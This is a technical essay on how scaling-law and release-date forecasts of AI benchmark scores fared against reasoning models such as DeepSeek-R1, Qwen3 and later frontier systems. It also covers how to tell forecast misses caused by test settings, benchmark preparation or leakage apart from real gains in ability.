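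| IFEval | 86.1 → 83.3 | −0.22 | 83.2 → 83.4 | +0.01 |

A fit on pretraining compute can't predict any of the gaps between V3 and R1. A curve that passed exactly through V3 would underpredict R1 by 41 points on AIME, 12 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on MMLU-Redux.

The MATH-500 gap is only 7 points because V3 already scored near the maximum, but measured in logits it is three-quarters as large as the AIME gap.

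Scores also rose much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives DeepSeek-V3-Base 87.2% on MMLU and 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1 90.8% and 84.0%. The two reports used different prompts, which could explain a few points but hardly the 24-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation, so long reasoning can help. On the leaderboard, base models were already close to the MMLU-Pro boundary, perhaps partly because models had no chance to reason there.

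*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, almost as much as R1, but only 68.9% on MMLU-Pro and 46.6% on IFEval. Later training stages raised those two scores to 84.0% and 83.3%. Two reasoning models with the same base can therefore differ by 37 points on following instructions, so "reasoning model" is too broad a category for predicting a fixed shift.

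### How the shift depends on size

The old maths boundary failed mainly at high compute, and Qwen3 shows a similar pattern. Switching on thinking raised AIME 2024 scores by 7 points in the model with 0.6 billion parameters (about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute) and by 35 points in the one with 1.7 billion (about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP). In the models with 4 billion parameters or more, the gain was between 46 and 50 points. Correcting every model's predicted score by the same number of points would therefore overcorrect the small models.

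On MMLU-Redux, gains ranged from 11 points for the smallest model to 3.5 for the largest. But measured in logits, which account for the ceiling on scores, the gain was between 0.41 and 0.59 at every size.

A model tested with thinking off may still have had reasoning training. Alibaba first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, its largest dense and mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models, to reason, and then taught them to answer without a chain of thought as well. Their scores with thinking off may already include some benefit from the reasoning training, so the gap between the two modes could understate its full effect.

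An older model with similar compute helps to estimate that effect. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens as its predecessor, Qwen2.5, so Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same training compute, about 6.9 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their base models also score about the same on MATH, at 61.6% for Qwen3-32B and 62.1% for Qwen2.5-72B.

After post-training, Qwen2.5-72B scores 18.9% on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-32B scores 31.0% with thinking off and 81.4% with thinking on. A compute curve drawn through the older model's score would underpredict Qwen3-32B by about 12 points with thinking off and 62 points with thinking on. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scores 1 point lower than the older model with thinking off and 4 points higher with thinking on. The base models were equally good at MATH, so the large AIME gap came mostly from post-training and the longer answers.

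### Compute that the fits leave out

Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning to the horizontal axis would do almost nothing to repair the curve for R1-Zero. The training had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, and DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. If every attempt had reached the limit, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so the total would be about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pretraining compute, ignoring the extra compute needed to process long texts.

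Adding 2% more compute moves a model by less than 0.01 on a log10 scale, and no plausible compute curve could predict the 62 points that R1-Zero gained on AIME from so small a change. The cost also suggests that post-training added little compute. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of making R1 at $300,000, which can only refer to post-training, because pretraining a model of this size costs millions.

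For Qwen3-235B, the main stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning was shorter still. *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that 170 steps on fewer than 4,000 problems raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. The model had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so these 15 points are only part of the gain. Developers of later models may use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which would be a better reason to include it in a fit. But reinforcement learning and pretraining have such different effects per FLOP that the fit would need a separate term for each.

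The fits also don't include the compute used to answer questions. The Qwen developers let users set a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of tokens for the chain of thought, and found that larger budgets consistently improved performance, so one model has a range of AIME scores. Anyone testing a forecast has to fix the mode and the token limit beforehand, and should report how many answers reached the limit.

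### Can one rise in ability explain the gaps?

Score-based predictions could still hold for reasoning models if scores on the input benchmarks rose in step with the target. The unequal gaps in logits do not rule this out. If each benchmark's logit is a linear function of one general ability, a rise in that ability raises each benchmark's logit in proportion to its slope, and AIME may have a steeper slope than MMLU-Redux. One can test this by estimating the slopes from older models and checking whether they also fit the reasoning models.

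No one appears to have fixed an observational scaling law before o1's release and then published its errors separately for o1, o3, R1 or later reasoning models. The same seems true of item-response models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. But the tables in *Qwen3 Technical Report* contain enough scores for a small retrospective test.

Six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, serve as the older models. Alibaba released them in September 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Least-squares fits to their scores give these two formulas:

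logit(AIME 2024) = −4.24 + 1.68 · logit(MMLU-Redux)

logit(AIME 2024) = −4.68 + 1.94 · logit(MATH-500)

The test set contains the two largest Qwen3 models described above, in both modes. It also contains every later model that the report compares with them and gives all three scores for. The table shows errors in percentage points, and positive values mean underprediction.

| Model | AIME 2024 score | Error of the MMLU-Redux formula | Error of the MATH-500 formula |
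|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.3 | +23 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | +28 | −11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | +36 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | +43 | −15 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.6 | +43 | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0 | +35 | −6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 81.4 | +41 | −9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 85.7 | +35 | −9 |
| **Ordinary** | | | |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 11.1 | −15 | +2 |
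| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | +6 | −2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 28.6 | +5 | +13 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 38.5 | −7 | −5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 31.0 | +9 | −2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 40.1 | +7 | −6 |

The MMLU-Redux formula did quite well on the ordinary models, with a mean signed error of +1 point, but its predictions were far too low for every reasoning model, by 36 points on average. A rise in general ability alone can't account for this. From V3 to R1, the MMLU-Redux score rose by 0.47 logits, which at the formula's slope of 1.68 should have raised the AIME score by 0.79 logits, but it rose by 1.81.

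The MATH-500 formula had a mean error of 0 on the ordinary models and −9 on the reasoning models. The relation between the two maths benchmarks held up much better, even though reasoning training raised both scores sharply. This is consistent with reasoning training improving a specific maths ability on top of a smaller general improvement.

Six models from one family are a weak basis for a fit, and the smallest has a lot of influence because its AIME score is only 0.9%. Leaving it out changes the mean error on the reasoning models from −9 to +10 with the MATH-500 formula and from +36 to +50 with the MMLU-Redux formula. It is therefore unclear whether the MATH-500 formula predicts too much or too little, but the MMLU-Redux formula clearly predicts too little with or without the smallest model. MATH-500 is also nearly saturated, so raising a model's score on it from 97% to 98% raises the AIME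 prediction from 89% to 95%.

A fit with several abilities could in principle handle this, provided its inputs still measure the ability that improved. Most of the inputs that Ruan and colleagues used test knowledge or common sense. GSM8K, the only one devoted to maths, leaves little room for improvement, since the Qwen3-235B base model already scores 94% on it. Their formulas would therefore probably predict scores that are too low for reasoning models on hard maths and programming. Predicting those scores well would require an unsaturated maths or programming benchmark among the inputs.

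Results also depended on which tasks the developers trained for. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. This gain of 0.29 logits is much smaller than the gain on LiveCodeBench, though both benchmarks test programming. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the small gain to long evaluation times, which had kept DeepSeek from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering. On C-SimpleQA, a Chinese factual quiz, R1 scored 63.7%, down from V3's 68.0%, and a general rise in ability cannot explain that drop.

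*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* found a similar difference between tasks. Models with a thinking mode did well on code but showed no comparable gain on legal and medical questions. GPT-OSS-20B ranked near the bottom overall despite its thinking mode, which the paper attributes to limited Arabic. The paper's evidence is weaker than the Qwen3 comparison because it compares different models instead of two modes of one model.

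### Recalibrating on one reasoning model

The closest published method for dealing with such a shift comes from Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*. They predict the scores of a large model from smaller members of its family. As in the observational scaling law, a few underlying skills determine the benchmark scores. Each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

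skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t

All families share the three slopes, but each has its own α, a measure of how efficiently it turns compute into that skill. Evaluating one model is enough to estimate α for a new family. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 leaderboard benchmarks with data from 30 families, such as Llama-3, Qwen2 and Yi-1.5, holding out families in turn. When they tested a base family, they left its instruction-tuned version out of the fit. But they did not split the models by date, so the test can't show how well a fit on models from before o1 would have predicted later ones.

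Their treatment of instruction tuning could still be useful for reasoning models. They count the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families, each with its own α. One could also treat the reasoning versions as a separate family, estimate the family's α from one small model, and use it to predict how the larger ones perform.

The Qwen3 scores allow a simplified check of this idea. Thinking raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-4B from 25.0% to 73.8%, or by 2.13 logits. Adding 2.13 logits to the thinking-off scores of the five larger models predicts their thinking-on scores to within about 2 points, whereas assuming that they all score 73.8% gives errors of 2 to 12 points. The same correction works badly for the two smaller models, with predictions 8 points too high for the 1.7 billion parameter model and 12 points too high for the smallest.

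Qwen3 is a favourable case because Alibaba trained most of the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones, which makes the family unusually uniform. For a new developer's models, the tester would also need to state how uncertain the correction is. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related model with prediction intervals, and a tester could register those intervals before the larger models came out.

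## Forecasts from release dates checked against later frontier models

A fit on release date can forecast models that nobody has trained yet, whereas recalibrating on one reasoning model requires that model to exist. Three such release-date fits can now be compared with later frontier models. One overpredicted the best coding scores by about 6 points. The other two extended older trends, one in a capability index and the other in the length of tasks that models can complete, and both forecasts were far too low after reasoning models arrived.

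### Agent scores forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best models would do on agent benchmarks 11 months later. In symbols, their line from date to ability and their S-curve from ability to score are

z = c · date + d

y = σ(e · z + f)

Here z is a model's Chatbot Arena rating and y is its benchmark score. They fitted the line only to models that set a new record at release, and the S-curve to all models. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

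logit(y) = e · c · date + (e · d + f)

so the predicted score in logits rises at a constant rate. If a new training method speeds up progress, the forecast will be too low.

In a backtest on 38 models, forecasts for record-setting models had a root mean squared error of 12.5 points when made from the release date alone. The error fell to 9.5 points when the date was used to predict a model's Arena rating first, and to 8.2 when it was used to predict the leading principal component. The real forecast used the Arena rating despite its larger error, because nearly every frontier model has one.

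The backtest is weak evidence for a forecast 11 months ahead, since some of its test windows lasted only two months. It also skipped any period in which no model set a record. The line predicts progress in every period, so skipping the stagnant ones omits cases where it predicted too much progress.

Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where a score of 1 is the human expert baseline). They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and the best public systems. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results of its actions.

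| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best systems | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best systems. The RE-Bench forecasts use scores that METR obtained without much effort to get the most out of the models.

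The best-systems forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, collected the developers' own figures on 11 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, GPT-5.2 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%. The best score was 6 points below the forecast of 87%, a signed error of −0.46 logits. A registration should state one number, because Pimpale and colleagues elsewhere in their paper give the forecasts as 55% and 85%, which would reduce the miss to 4 points.

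A 6-point miss is a good result for this method. It is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, and a forecast that assumed no progress would have been 19 points too low, since the best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% in 2024.

More surprisingly, the best of these scores fell below the forecast even with reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the shift to reasoning. Scaffolds may explain part of the gap. The forecast used the highest scores on public leaderboards, where teams often tune their systems to the benchmark, while Buntz's figures come from the model developers. If a specialist team had a better result by January, the true error was smaller.

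Faulty tests in the benchmark may also have held the scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, selected because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed these and solved every other problem would score 84%, but Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%. Reaching 90% would require passing at least 32 of the faulty problems.

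But models can score above 84%, because the audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, the 6-point miss is not enough to determine whether coding ability grew more slowly than predicted. The registered error is still −6 points, since the forecast was for the benchmark as it stood.

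No one appears to have published a January 2026 result that could test the 54% forecast. The simple scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Comparing 54% with Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% would suggest that the forecast was 27 points too low, but the scaffold could account for the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold, 29 points below the best public system using the same model.

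That difference is 1.21 logits. Subtracting it from Claude Opus 4.5's score gives 56%, close to the forecast. This estimate is rough because newer models may depend less on an elaborate scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, so a tester could check the forecast directly by running a model from that period with the original scaffold and limits.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no upper limit, so it can show large underpredictions that a percentage score would hide by stopping at 100.

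Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores among models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

To test the older trend, the table starts with GPT-4 Turbo, which was released on 9 April 2024 and scored 127.6 in the 1 September 2026 edition of the index. It adds 8.3 points a year to that score and compares the results with the scores of later record-setting models. The observed scores all come from the same edition except the 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after that edition and Epoch AI scored in September.

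| Model | Release | Predicted | Observed | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 129.3 | 130.0 | +0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 133.4 | 142.7 | +9.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138.7 | 150.0 | +11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 141.6 | 155.1 | +13.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 145.7 | 162.5 | +16.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 147.6 | 167 | +19 |

The prediction for September 2026 was 19 points too low, an error nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the earlier rate, the best model would not have reached 167 until the end of 2028. Uncertainty about that rate does not explain the error. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models, 90% of the estimates for the earlier rate fell between 6 and 11 points a year. Those rates give 142 to 154 for September 2026, so even the highest prediction is 13 points too low.

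The error rose by almost 9 points between June and December 2024, when o1 arrived, and then by another 7.5 points over the next year and a half. So the old line missed a jump, and its slope was too shallow for the progress that followed. Raising the line in December 2024 without changing its slope would not have been enough, because the error would still have grown by about 5 points a year.

This pattern may also explain why the estimated bend comes five months before the first o1 models. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so they could not represent a sudden jump. If a jump occurred in September, the best-fitting bend would tend to come earlier, so that the second line could rise high enough in time. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so April 2024 is too uncertain to treat as the moment when something changed.

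These errors show how large a miss can be, but they do not come from a registered forecast. No one knew in April 2024 that the trend was about to bend. The rate of 8.3 also depends slightly on later scores, because Epoch AI fitted both lines together. The observed scores come from a re-estimated scale, and Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that refitting can move earlier scores by a few points. Llama 3-70B has 119.1 in the data behind the two-line fit and 122.6 in the September 2026 edition, while GPT-4 moved by only 0.4. Shifts of this size matter for a 2-point error but not for a 19-point one.

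A forecast based only on recent models could have been much worse. On the current scale, the record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Extending that rate gives 131 for September 2026, which is 36 points too low. Epoch AI's rate was more accurate than one based on the apparent stagnation of 2023 because its analysis included older models.

#### Which curve would have predicted best?

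Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of trend curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It uses a rolling test that refits each curve after adding one observation at a time. The main measure is each curve's error over the following six months.

Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon (discussed below), a combined maths index and an index based on WeirdML (a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks). On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

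These curves were fitted without the test data, but a forecaster could not have used the winning method from the start, because the first test for the index used data up to June 2024, before there were any reasoning models to put on a second line. Epoch AI chose the two categories after seeing that reasoning models mattered. The result supports using separate lines from now on, but it does not show that a forecaster in mid-2024 could have predicted the jump.

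Several accelerating curves did about as well as the separate lines on individual measures, so the test did not establish how quickly progress will continue. A straight line and a gentle exponential may give almost the same forecast over six months, but over three years the choice between them can affect the forecast more than all the uncertainty about either curve's coefficients.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, so a date-based forecast for another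 subject should not simply assume the same rate.

#### A forecast that is still open

Epoch AI has also published a forecast that can be tested on new models. It fitted a straight line to the index scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026, and extended the line to January 2027. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The 90% prediction interval for the next record combines the uncertainty in the index scores with the usual scatter of records around the line.

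For 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is inside the interval and 1.7 points above the line. This is a clean release-date holdout, but one model released two days after the cutoff is a very easy test. Adding 8.3 points a year to Claude Fable 5's June score would have predicted 164.4, only 2.6 points too low. Over three months, the old and new rates of progress give similar forecasts if they start from the latest record.

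Claude Fable 5 already had 162.5, so a new record would also exceed the interval's lower limit almost by definition, and only an unexpectedly strong model could have fallen outside the interval. If progress had stopped, there would have been no new record to count as a failure. A better registration would forecast the best score on a fixed date and count an unchanged record as a result.

The line is more likely to be wrong for later releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The line predicts a score of 168.2 for that date, with an interval from 164.7 to 174.3. A score of 174 would count as a success despite being nearly 6 points above the line, so a tester should report the signed error as well as whether the score fell inside the interval.

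### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

Exponential growth makes errors in minutes misleading, since a forecast that is 50% too low misses by 5 minutes on a 10-minute horizon and by 5 hours on a 10-hour one. It is better to measure the error in doublings:

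error in doublings = log₂(observed horizon / predicted horizon)

A value of +1 means that the model's horizon was twice as long as predicted.

The forecast can be reconstructed from Epoch AI's list of the horizons METR measured with its original tasks. Nine models up to February 2025 set a record for the longest horizon, from GPT-2 XL at about two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. A least-squares line through the logarithms of their horizons has a doubling time of 198 days, close to METR's own estimate. The table compares this line with the horizons of four later models, in minutes.

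| Model | Release | Predicted | Measured | METR's range | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 58 | 91 | 46–163 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87 | 137 | 67–271 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 125 | 162 | 75–348 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 127 | 289 | 109–1,225 | 2.3 |

All four horizons were longer than predicted, by 0.4 to 1.2 doublings. But each prediction lies within METR's range for that model, so no single result rules out the line. The results are also not independent, because METR gave the models the same tasks. If those tasks happened to suit newer models, all four horizons would be too long.

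Other accounts of the same period point to faster growth. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the horizon for software engineering and related research tasks rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. A seven-month doubling time would have taken it to about 80 minutes.

The forecast error was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR estimates its horizon at about 12 hours. The line through the nine older records gives 2 hours and 44 minutes, less than a quarter of that estimate, for an error of +2.1 doublings. The line does not reach 12 hours until April 2027, 14 months after release.

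METR had changed its measurements in the meantime. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new tasks raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes, and lowered GPT-4's from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. This made the historical trend steeper even though the models had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

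These changes are too small to explain the forecast error. Dividing 12 hours by 1.11 to undo the effect of the new tasks, then subtracting another 20%, still leaves more than 8 hours, about three times the prediction. This adjustment is rough because a change of tasks can affect Claude Opus 4.6 differently from Claude Opus 4.5. A proper comparison would measure the old and new models on the same tasks with the same method, fit the line only to models released through February 2025, and compare its predictions with the later models' results.

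The choice of starting date also contributed to the error. The models from 2019 and 2020 are far from the others in time, so they strongly influence the slope. A line fitted only to the five records from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onward, from June 2024 to February 2025, has a doubling time of about five months. It predicts 188 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The prediction for Opus 4.6 is still too low, but by 1.5 doublings instead of 2.1.

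Relying on that shorter line would have been hard to justify in March 2025. Five models over eight months are a small sample, and three of them were reasoning models, so the line mixed progress within each type of model with the jump from one type to the other. A forecaster could have registered both lines and reported the range between them. For Claude Opus 4.6, that range would have been 2.7 to 4.4 hours, which is also too low.

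Later measurements can show that the old line predicted too low, but not by how much. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That lower limit is more than four times the old line's prediction for that spring. Calculating an average error from such results would require a method that allows for lower limits, because treating 16 hours as the exact value would understate the error.

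## Finding the cause of a miss and revising the fit

Suppose a tester runs four new models and all of them beat the forecast, by 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0 logits. The errors show that the curve is too low for these models, but not why. The test settings may have changed, the developers may have prepared the models for this type of question, the questions may have leaked into the training data, or the available scores may have been selected to make the models look good. A new training method may also have made the models better. The tester should find the cause before changing the curve, because only some of these causes will also affect the next model.

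| Check | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test settings | Run old and new models under both the old and the new settings | The error shrinks when the settings match |
| 2. Preparation for the task | Change the question format, or fine-tune all models on the same task data | The gap between old and new models shrinks |
| 3. Leaked questions | Compare published questions with similar ones written after the model's release | The model does unusually well only on the published ones |
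| 4. Selective reporting | Score every eligible model with a fixed number of runs | The average error falls once the missing results are in |
| 5. A change in training | Compare models that differ only in the new method | The gain appears only with the new method, including on fresh questions |

The check of test settings comes first because the other comparisons are hard to interpret until all the models are tested the same way. The check for a change in training comes last because the other causes can produce similar misses. Several causes can act at once, so it helps to record how much of the miss remains after each check. If matching the settings reduces the average miss from 0.7 to 0.5 logits, the settings account for 0.2 logits.

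Reasoning models complicate the first check. Running a new model with an old token limit may remove its advantage, but the model may be able to use the extra tokens only because of its training. The tester should also give an old model the larger limit. If the old model's score barely changes, the limit alone doesn't explain the miss.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the second cause in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. It doesn't require the test questions themselves, and they don't consider it cheating. For example, the Qwen1.5 developers included instruction data in pretraining, and the Gemma and Llama-3 developers chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark results.

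*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats "biased overtraining" on a task as a form of cheating, separate from contamination with test questions.

Preparation for a benchmark can be systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to rank the rest of the data pool. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so a search for copied questions would probably miss this kind of preparation.

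Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the same software for all. They split the models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Models start to beat guessing when log C reaches cₑ, and α is the slope of accuracy against log C after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average gap between newer and older models at equal compute. ε is the remaining error. The standard errors were calculated with models grouped by family instead of treated as independent.

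The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones. The gap fell to −0.5 points on MMLU and also became small and statistically insignificant on GSM8K.

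A second analysis uses a more flexible compute curve and splits the gap into the part that arises through task preparation and the rest. The table gives percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before fine-tuning, first regression | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Part due to task preparation | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Part that remains | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

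The parts don't add up exactly to the gap because they come from different regressions. The GSM8K estimate is also fairly imprecise. Its standard error is 3.2, so there could still be a remaining gap of about 6 points in either direction.

The researchers also reproduced the gap using only older models. Fine-tuned copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. A classifier given only compute and GSM8K accuracy distinguished older models from newer ones 74% of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, this fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

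#### Is it preparation, leakage or real ability?

Changing the question format helps to separate preparation from leakage. The standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag use a "cloze" format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at handling lettered options. Switching MMLU to the cloze format removed their advantage there too.

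Preparation is harder to separate from real ability, because fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model maths as well as the style of the test. Equal GSM8K scores afterwards therefore show only that a modest amount of training could bring the older models level with the newer ones. The newer models may still have been better at maths before the fine-tuning. The MMLU result is easier to interpret, because the fine-tuning questions came from other benchmarks and the cloze test gave the same result without any training.

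The same fine-tuning closed less of the gap on some harder benchmarks. It removed the gap on GPQA and MUSR, and on BIG-Bench Hard it reduced the gap by 40%, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. But it reduced the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, and significant gaps remained. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data didn't resemble these two tests closely enough. For instance, most of the multiple-choice questions in the data had four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. Cutting the MMLU-Pro questions to four options reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant.

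MATH Level 5 is also the benchmark on which later models most often exceeded the old capability boundary. These results don't show how much of that miss came from preparation and how much from better mathematical ability.

### What the gaps mean for a release-date holdout

A compute curve fitted to models from before November 2023 would have underpredicted later base models by roughly 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. This gap appeared well before the first reasoning models. The figures only approximate the forecast error, because the regression estimated its slope using models from both before and after the cutoff. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

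Differences in preparation can also be mistaken for differences in ability when the models are split in other ways, such as by holding out whole families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, models trained on English and Chinese text beat mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Again, no significant gap remained after fine-tuning.

The gap was smaller among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, probably because instruction data often includes benchmark-style tasks. The best older models had already been trained on similar tasks, which may be one reason the boundaries for post-trained models stayed accurate on four of six benchmarks.

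A score-based forecast will be too low if developers prepare a model for the target benchmark but not for the input benchmarks, and too high if they do the reverse. In the May 2024 formula for GSM8K with chain of thought, for example, an MMLU score 7.3 points higher would raise a prediction of 50% to 59%, even if the model's maths hadn't improved.

Whether to adjust for preparation depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecast of next year's leaderboard should include the effect of preparation, because it raises the scores that will appear there. To compare underlying ability, forecasters should give all models the same preparation, which can also make a compute curve more accurate. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

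Fine-tuning the models for this adjustment took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with about 400 for all the evaluations. Testing a few models in a second question format takes much less compute and is a sensible place to start.

### Adjusting reasoning models

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that the original adjustment was unstable for reasoning tasks. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a 1.5 billion parameter maths model on different reasoning datasets, using 1,000 examples each time. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, which is larger than many forecast errors one would want to explain.

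The alternative method uses reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first learns the format by practising on one question with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and is rewarded for attempts that agree with its most common answer. Changing the question used in the first step altered the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point. Scores were also nearly the same on questions left out of the practice, which makes simple overfitting unlikely.

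Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that various researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. The gap almost disappeared after all the models received the two-step treatment, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, kept a consistent lead.

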